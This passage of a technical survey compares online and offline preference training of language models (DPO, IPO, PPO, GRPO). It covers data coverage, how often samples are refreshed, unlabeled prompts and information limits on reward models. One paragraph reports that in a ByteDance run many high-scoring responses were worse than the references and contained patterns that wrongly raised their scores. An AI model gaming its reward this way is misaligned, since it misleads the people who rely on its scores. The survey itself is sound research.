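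The experiments used four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and Chatbot Arena comparisons. For each, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model replaced human raters. It relabeled all the original pairs and later judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same preferences. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online method first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then sampled two responses per prompt from the current policy and used the fitted model to choose the preferred one. Both methods therefore relied on the same preference labels.

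Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They pooled offline runs with different learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, but used one fixed setting for the online method. Even so, the online method generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on the summary and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

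To test whether better data coverage explained the lead, the researchers saved every pair the online run generated, along with its label. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because both start from the same model and make the same updates. The researchers confirmed this, apart from small numerical differences between machines. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again, trying several learning rates and regularization strengths.

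Shuffling removed most of the advantage on three datasets, where the policy trained on shuffled online data did little better than one trained on the original pairs. On Chatbot Arena, the shuffled-data policy came much closer to the online result. Performance did not suffer from a small amount of shuffling, but it dropped once the order became random enough.

It is hard to explain this result with any theory based on the exact minimizer of a loss. Shuffling a fixed set of pairs doesn't change the average loss, the number of pairs, the labels, the dimension or the coverage, so a bound that depends only on those quantities is the same for the shuffled and unshuffled runs. The difference has to come from the path that training takes. In a shuffled run, the policy begins by learning from pairs that much later policies produced, and it ends with pairs that it might have produced at the start.

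Tang and colleagues present the experiment as evidence against data coverage as the explanation for the gap, but by coverage they mean the diversity of the responses. The theorems in the coverage section use a density ratio, the factor by which a response is more likely under the trained policy than in the data. By that measure, the shuffled data also cover the policies from the online run well. The run had 4,000 steps, and each step's policy supplied 1/4,000 of the pairs, so none of those policies can make a response more than 4,000 times as likely as it is in the pooled data. That is far below the factors of hundreds of millions that the theorems allow for PPO at a low temperature. The theorem for DPO, however, requires coverage of every possible policy, including ones that the online run never produced. An offline run can end up with one of those, so the experiment doesn't contradict the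 theorem, but it does show that covering the good policies isn't enough.

### Other explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues tested whether better pairs would help offline training by sampling both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and having the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy, even with a tuned learning rate and five times as many steps. Under idealized theory, the trained policy should beat the policy that generated the data, but here it did far worse. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data give every possible response some probability.

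Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. It did better on pairs from the starting policy and the online policy at step 800 than on pairs from the online policy at steps 800 and 4,000. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself. The original pairs were also hard to beat, probably because the supervised stage had trained the starting policy to imitate those responses. DPO users may therefore gain more from responses that resemble the model's own than from better responses written by a stronger model.

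Another possibility is that preference models rank responses more accurately than policies do. Tang and colleagues found training accuracy between 70% and 90% for preference models, against a peak of about 70% for offline policies. But offline policies that ranked more accurately did not tend to write better responses, and online policies wrote better responses than offline ones despite ranking the original pairs no better than chance. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than online training did, a sign of the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied.

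When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, online training still beat offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. Unlike with IPO, however, offline training on the shuffled online data performed about as well as the online run. Coverage therefore explains the gap well when the loss only raises the probability of winners, but poorly when it also lowers the probability of losers. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy would never produce has side effects on other responses, while raising the probability of a good response is useful at any stage of training.

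They also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On two of three datasets, the larger models came much closer to the online result when trained on shuffled online data. The gap between online training and standard offline training also shrank, but more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for large models than for the small ones in the main experiments. All of these models are small by current standards.

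### One batch of new samples

Swamy and colleagues also used DPO with identical settings for both online and offline training. They trained models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the results. Before training, the online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. It did not refresh these samples during training, so even their "online" DPO is closer to a single round of iterative DPO.

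One round of training on freshly sampled data gave DPO a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, and both runs took the same number of gradient steps. A second round, starting from the offline DPO policy, improved on that policy again without new human labels. A second pass over the original data did not close the gap for offline DPO.

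They then tried to find out which ingredient mattered:

- **The penalty.** The online and offline runs used the same form of penalty and still differed. In the run that began from the offline DPO policy, that policy also became the reference, which let the model move further from the supervised model in total.
- **More prompts.** Sampling summaries for the prompts in the supervised dataset nearly tripled the online training set and barely changed the win rate.
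- **The source of the pairs.** When the preference pairs came only from the supervised model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, one online round from that model did about as well as offline DPO. A further round from the DPO policy still helped.
- **The type of reward model.** The explicit reward model ranked summaries more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

The experiment that varied the source of the pairs may be the most informative. On the original human comparisons, which came from many different policies, online DPO led by more than 10 points. When the pairs came from the policy that DPO was about to train, the lead from a single round disappeared. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding about responses from the starting policy.

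It fits less easily with Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Judging was still easier when the pairs came from the supervised model, so a reward model should arguably have kept some advantage. Swamy and colleagues do have other support for their explanation. On two-word summaries, where judging should be about as hard as writing, an online round gained at most about 1 point, and it gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A second pass of offline DPO slightly raised the ROUGE-L score, so the online round still had room to improve it.

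### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues examined how quickly samples might go stale as the policy changes by varying the number of training steps between updates to the model that generates the responses. Their offline DPO run used responses from the starting model, so the baseline began with on-policy data, unlike most DPO benchmarks.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math, 500 problems | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
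|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On math, refreshing the samples every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the four refreshed runs, including GRPO, are indistinguishable. For instruction following, refreshing every 100 steps made training unstable with the team's settings, and refreshing every 10 steps was enough on AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard scores appear to rise with more frequent refreshing when GPT-4o is the judge. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, refreshing every 10, 5 and 1 steps gave scores of 61.1, 58.5 and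 62.8, with no clear trend.

These results agree with the partial shuffling experiment, in which slightly stale data did no harm. Using slightly stale data also makes online DPO much faster, since many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues.

Fresh samples alone did not make training stable. On math, when the team kept the reference policy fixed while the generating model changed, responses became very short and rewards fell. Updating the reference policy along with the generating model reduced this risk. PPO's best code results also came from a slowly moving reference policy, so some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may depend on relaxing the original KL penalty. Training on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer, instead of one pair per problem, made no substantial difference.

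Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that few refreshes are needed. Their sampler chooses pairs before training to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about the reward in any feature direction. They prove that with those pairs and some on-policy data, DPO converges in two rounds, without the large coverage constant that normally appears. They also prove that methods trained on the difference between two rewards converge faster than methods trained on a label for the winner, because they avoid the randomness of the labels. PPO also uses the size of the reward, which a DPO label discards. In the paper's language-model experiments, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily, whereas existing iterative methods sometimes got worse in later rounds.

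### Where fresh samples help less

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied sampling from the current policy on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and full-size models. Sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. When they were already likely, ordinary supervised training on good examples could work well, and neither sampling nor lowering the probability of bad responses was necessarily useful.

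Tajwar and colleagues separate two features of PPO, sampling new responses and lowering the probability of responses with below-average reward. DPO has only the second, since it lowers the probability of the rejected response. They found that each feature improves on plain supervised training and that the benefits add up, so DPO with fresh samples should do better than DPO alone. They also classify PPO that uses a learned reward model as learning from a fixed dataset.

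Fresh data can even be less effective than a fixed dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (August 2025) reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, an open chat model. Its explanation is that a model first needs diverse examples to learn the preferences at all, and only later benefits from high-quality ones. A model's own samples may not be diverse enough for the early stage. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes online preference training in general as a way to reshape what the model already produces rather than reach new kinds of responses.

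This limit may help explain the code results, where iterative DPO ended below its own starting model even though its labels came from test cases. On APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and used solutions from the dataset when none passed. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any math problem whose samples were all right or all wrong, and kept generating new samples during training. Their online DPO matched GRPO on checkable answers. The two teams also used different tasks, models and settings, so it is unclear how much the choice of pairs contributed. DPO solved nothing when trained on the fixed CodeContests pairs, which contained only programs from the dataset. These pairs resemble the least successful data in Tang and colleagues' experiments, where neither response came from the starting policy.

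### How much of the gap each change closes

The table compares each change with the online method in the same study, starting from the gap between that method and standard offline DPO or IPO. For SafeRLHF, it uses PPO runs that started from the same supervised model wherever Xu and colleagues report them. Unlabeled sampling and better-covering data close part of the gap, but new labels on the policy's latest responses often close all of it, at least on math and chat. The main exceptions are code and helpfulness on SafeRLHF.

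| Change to DPO or IPO | Online method | Original gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on safe responses, SafeRLHF | PPO | 44.1 points in safety; 5.88 in helpfulness | 37% of the safety gap; none of the helpfulness gap |
| Four rounds of iterative DPO, SafeRLHF | PPO | The same | All of the safety gap; none of the helpfulness gap |
| Iterative DPO, HH-RLHF | PPO | 0.107 in reward | 63% |
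| Iterative DPO, CodeContests | PPO | 22.4 points | 14% |
| KL penalty on unlabeled samples (HyPO), summaries | PPO, from another study | Not measured | 4 to 6 points gained, with PPO still ahead |
| Shuffled data from an online run | Online IPO | Varies by dataset | Little, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Pairs sampled from the starting model, summaries | One round of online DPO | 10 to 12 points | About all, with GPT-4o labels |
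| Refresh every 100 steps, math | GRPO | 4.4 points | All |
| Refresh every 10 steps, AlpacaEval | GRPO | 16.7 points | All |
| Refresh every 10, 5 or 1 steps, Arena-Hard | GRPO | 16.1 points | 30%, 72% or 76% |

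## Whether PPO gains by reusing preference data on new responses and prompts

PPO can get more use out of a fixed set of human comparisons than standard DPO can. Without any new human judgments, it can reuse the reward model's training prompts, score any number of new responses to them, and add unlabeled prompts. Each kind of reuse affects a different source of error, and some can hurt PPO.

### One dataset for both stages

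Nika and colleagues' guarantees assume that the reward and policy stages use independent data. Benchmarks often break this assumption. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used one dataset for both stages.

Nika and colleagues suggest splitting the pairs into two batches, and note that the bounds would shrink at the same rate because each batch would still grow in proportion to $n$. But the split makes the constant worse, which matters in a comparison with DPO because DPO can use every pair. An even split halves the reward model's data and raises its main term, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, by 41%, from 0.29 to 0.41 with 60,908 pairs and 5,120 features. According to the sparse-reward theory of Shi and colleagues, DPO needs 1.6 to 2.8 times as many pairs as the reward model at this scale. An even split would cut that ratio to between 0.8 and 1.4, which removes most or all of PPO's advantage.

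The loss in benchmark points is harder to estimate. Judging by DPO's scores at two dataset sizes, doubling the number of pairs adds between 0.2 and 0.5 points. If PPO loses as much when its reward model has half the data, an even split would remove between a third and three quarters of its average 0.7-point lead.

An uneven split raises the main term less, because the policy stage needs prompts but no labels, so most pairs can go to the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) used 33,135 pairs for the reward model and 8,284 for the policy, which raises the main term by only 12%. A developer with a separate supply of unlabeled prompts could give the reward model every pair and still satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

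Reusing the pairs could do harm if the reward model memorizes its labels. If people choose the better of two answers 73% of the time, a prompt's single label has a 27% chance of being wrong. A reward model that has memorized a wrong label will rank the two answers wrongly, and PPO will then train on that prompt. On a new prompt, the reward model would have to rely on patterns from many pairs, which average out some of the noise. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes this kind of overfitting in reward models whose loss on test pairs gets worse after a single pass through the training data.

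DPO fits the same wrong label on the same prompt as PPO's reward model does, often for longer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained its reward models for one pass and its DPO models for three. So although reusing the pairs violates the theorem's assumptions about PPO, it probably doesn't put PPO at a disadvantage to DPO.

### New responses without new labels

However many responses a fitted reward model scores, the data processing inequality means that its scores contain no more information about people's preferences than the original labels did. For given prompts and responses, the labels depend on the true reward, the fitted reward $\hat r$ depends on the labels, and the scored samples depend on the fitted reward, so

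$$I(r^*;\text{scored samples}) \;\le\; I(r^*;\hat r) \;\le\; I(r^*;\text{labels}) \;\le\; n \text{ bits}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, so 60,908 labels carry at most about 7.6 kilobytes. Fitting a reward model can lose some of this information but can't add to it, so it is surprising that PPO ever beats a method that trains on the labels directly.

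However, the inequality limits only the information available, not how well a training algorithm uses it. The fitted reward determines the best policy exactly, but the formula for that policy includes a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Swamy and colleagues note that a developer could in theory compute the policy without sampling by working backward from the last token. That is impossible at this size, so PPO estimates the sum from samples. More samples reduce the error in computing the best policy for the fitted reward, but they do not correct errors in the reward.

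Swamy and colleagues compare redundant samples to extra filled-in cells in a Sudoku. These cells follow from the given clues, so they add no information, but they make the puzzle easier to solve.

The computing error appears to be large. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports GSM8K math scores for PPO and for best-of-16, which uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model. The starting model alone scored 46.0%. With a 13B reward model, PPO reached 53.0% and best-of-16 reached 60.5%. With a 70B reward model fitted to the same pairs, PPO reached 58.0% and best-of-16 reached 67.0%. PPO therefore improved on the starting model by only about half as much as best-of-16 did with the same reward model.

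The KL penalty probably doesn't explain that shortfall. Best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely, so a policy that imitated it would have a KL divergence of at most $\log 16 \approx 2.8$. The policies in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments reached KL divergences at least ten times as large.

Sampling more responses per prompt helps PPO only up to a point. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with PPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per prompt, increasing the batch size in proportion to keep the number of updates constant. Most of the improvement came between one and four responses. At 16, the score on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, dropped sharply. PPO also gained much less than best-of-$N$ selection with the same reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports a similar limit. In its faster,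 large-batch setup, the overall score stayed at 61.1 with two responses per prompt and rose to 61.4 with four responses and a smaller prompt batch, still below the standard setup's 61.7.

Performance should plateau as the number of samples grows if sampling reduces only the computing error. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the random error in an average, and quadrupling it again removes only half of what is left. The errors in the reward model stay the same, and a policy that optimizes the fitted reward more thoroughly may exploit them more.

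The information argument also leaves out pretraining. It treats the labels as the only link between the true reward and the fitted one, but a reward model starts from a network pretrained on a great deal of human writing. When the reward model is the same size as the policy, both start with similar knowledge. A 70B reward model may contain information that a 13B policy lacks, and its scores can pass some of that on. This could explain why PPO scored 5 points higher on GSM8K with the 70B reward model, even though the labels were the same. Standard DPO cannot use the larger network, so a PPO lead of this kind comes from unequal information and is weak evidence about the two algorithms.

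Some recent methods depend on such knowledge. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) derives a reward from token probabilities and uses no preference labels. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, can train on some claims without labels by rewarding agreement among the policy's own verdicts. Agreement is a useful signal only if the model can already judge most claims correctly.

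### Prompts that nobody labeled

Unlabeled prompts are cheap, and a reward model can score responses to any of them. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, set out how these prompts might help. They compare a method that trains on new responses to the labeled prompts with one that uses only the responses in the pairs. With no KL penalty, their bounds on the suboptimality gap are

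$$G(\pi_{\text{new responses}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s, \qquad G(\pi_{\text{pairs only}}) \le 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a.$$

The term $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error the reward model makes on any response. The term $\varepsilon_s$ comes from averaging over the training prompts instead of all prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ comes from averaging over a few of the policy's responses instead of all of them. Each term has a factor of 2 because the proof uses each approximation twice, once for the best policy and once for the learned one. New responses remove $\varepsilon_a$, and extra prompts should reduce $\varepsilon_s$. Neither changes $\varepsilon_r$, which only more labels can reduce.

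The bounds usefully list the errors but can't measure them. The definition of $\varepsilon_s$ allows any reward function between 0 and 1, including one that gives 1 to every training prompt and 0 to all others. If new prompts rarely repeat training prompts, $\varepsilon_s$ is then close to 1, and both bounds exceed the largest possible gap. The link to DPO is also loose, because at $\beta = 0$ the DPO loss is the same for every policy. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as basic.

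Their simulations are more informative. In two of them, a prompt is a number between 0 and 1, there are four possible responses, and the data contain 20 pairs. In the third, a prompt is a list of 50 numbers, there are ten possible responses and 50 pairs, and the reward model and policy are small neural networks. The table gives the suboptimality gap, so lower is better. The last column shows results with ten times as many unlabeled prompts as pairs.

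| Simulation | DPO | New responses to the labeled prompts | New responses to unlabeled prompts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, reward and policy share features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, reward and policy have different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

The difference in the first row is odd because DPO and RLHF have the same solution when they share features, so neither new responses nor new prompts should matter. Li and colleagues take it as evidence that extra data help even when the two models are equally capable, but incomplete training is a likelier cause. They used $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the policy's ideal weights 100 times as large as the reward model's, and gradient ascent may have stopped well short of them.

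In the second row, the reward model has the right features but the policy does not. Shi and colleagues' theory predicts that RLHF will outperform DPO in that case, and nearly all of the gain comes from new responses.

Only the neural network simulation shows a large benefit from unlabeled prompts. Adding twice as many unlabeled prompts as pairs cut the gap from 0.323 to 0.197, and adding ten times as many cut it only a little further. A policy trained on 50 prompts can easily fail to generalize, so 100 more help a great deal. Language model benchmarks start with tens of thousands of prompts, which may be why Swamy and colleagues saw almost no improvement in summaries when they nearly tripled their training set with unlabeled prompts.

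### What unlabeled prompts did for language models

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* first tested how the choice of prompts affects a single skill, math. The team trained models with PPO on the GSM8K training questions, on math questions from other sources, or on 20,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback, and repeated this with four reward models. With the GSM8K questions and a 70B reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. PPO reached 58% with general prompts and a 70B reward model, so most of the gain did not require matching prompts.

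Weaker reward models worked poorly with the new prompts. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with either set of math questions than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. The team suggests that it generalized badly to prompts unlike those it was trained on. The 70B model trained on UltraFeedback did well with the GSM8K questions but poorly with math questions from other sources.

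The team then tried to improve the model's general performance. They collected 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 coding prompts, combined them with UltraFeedback's, and drew a random sample of 60,908 to change the mix of prompts but not their number.

| Reward model | Overall score: UltraFeedback prompts | Overall score: mixed prompts | GSM8K: UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K: mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
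| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, data mixture | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, data mixture | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

The overall score fell slightly with every reward model, while some math scores rose and others fell. Adding all the new prompts without reducing the total did no better.

The same change hurt Llama 3 8B far more. Using a 70B reward model, PPO scored 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 with the mixture. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6 and coding from 55.0 to 48.2, although the added prompts were about math and code. Changing only the prompts turned a 1.7-point lead over DPO into a 5.2-point deficit. The paper does not explain the drop. The reward model may have given bad scores on the new prompts, or PPO may have become unstable, since the team kept the settings it had tuned on Llama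 2.

Unlabeled prompts cannot explain PPO's average lead of 0.7 points in that study, because in those runs PPO used only the prompts from the labeled pairs. If reuse contributed to the lead, it did so through new responses.

The same problem has occurred with much larger prompt sets. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an original one million at ByteDance and saw no improvement. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer, which was either a known solution or the best of several samples from the starting model. It rated the response above the reference for about 90% of the new prompts. When the team read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that wrongly raised their scores. These problems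 were more common and more severe at higher scores.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the new prompts with the lowest 10% of scores and trained on code and math first. Together, these changes raised the score on their test set by 1.1 points over training on the original one million prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou and colleagues also found that more policy-training data brought only marginal gains while the reward kept rising. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

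New prompts seem useful when the model has already trained on the old ones. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), policies trained on GSM8K and MATH questions generalized poorly to the test questions. The team suspected overfitting, because the models had already seen the training questions during supervised learning, and added 12,500 new ones.

Li and colleagues write that reward-model-free methods such as DPO can't learn from prompts alone. This is true of standard DPO, but its implicit reward can be used to label new data. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes SPA, which generates several responses to unseen prompts and labels them with this implicit reward. Reward models can also learn from their own labels. *PerSPL* (2026) fits a reward model to labeled comparisons, uses it to label more, and trains a new model on the original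 labels and the high-confidence new ones. The data processing inequality applies to all of these methods. Because PPO and a self-labeling version of DPO can both reuse their data, PPO's advantage would have to come from the accuracy of its reward model.

### When every sample brings a true label

The data processing inequality does not limit PPO on programming tasks, because test cases give every new program a true label. A comparison of the methods should then count the true labels each one used, whether they came from people, another model's judgments or test runs.

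| Comparison | True labels for DPO | True labels for PPO | Scores from a fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, UltraFeedback | 60,908 pairs | The same 60,908 pairs | One response per prompt |
| Xu and colleagues, APPS, iterative DPO | Five programs per problem | At least 16 programs per problem over the full run | None |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests, standard DPO | Programs already in the dataset | Every program it sampled | None |

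The difference matters most on hard problems. If each program has a 4% chance of passing the tests, a set of five contains a correct one 18% of the time, and a set of 16 contains one 48% of the time. PPO's samples also become more useful as the policy improves, because more of them pass.

The ByteDance run trained a single model with both kinds of reward. Unit tests scored the code, while a learned reward model scored creative writing and instruction following. Coding scores rose steadily throughout training, while scores on the other two tasks rose and then fell.

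In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, the policy trained on 2 million responses scored by a reward model trained on at most 60,000 labeled samples, a ratio of at least 33 to 1. The team tried to train the policy and reward model in one shared network but gave up because this imbalance made the reward part overfit.

Unequal numbers of true labels can explain why DPO gained less than PPO on code, but they can't explain why iterative DPO ended below its starting model, which had been trained without test results. Separating the two effects would require giving both methods the same number of test runs on the same schedule. Lanchantin and colleagues' math experiments, in which online DPO matched GRPO, come closest to this comparison.
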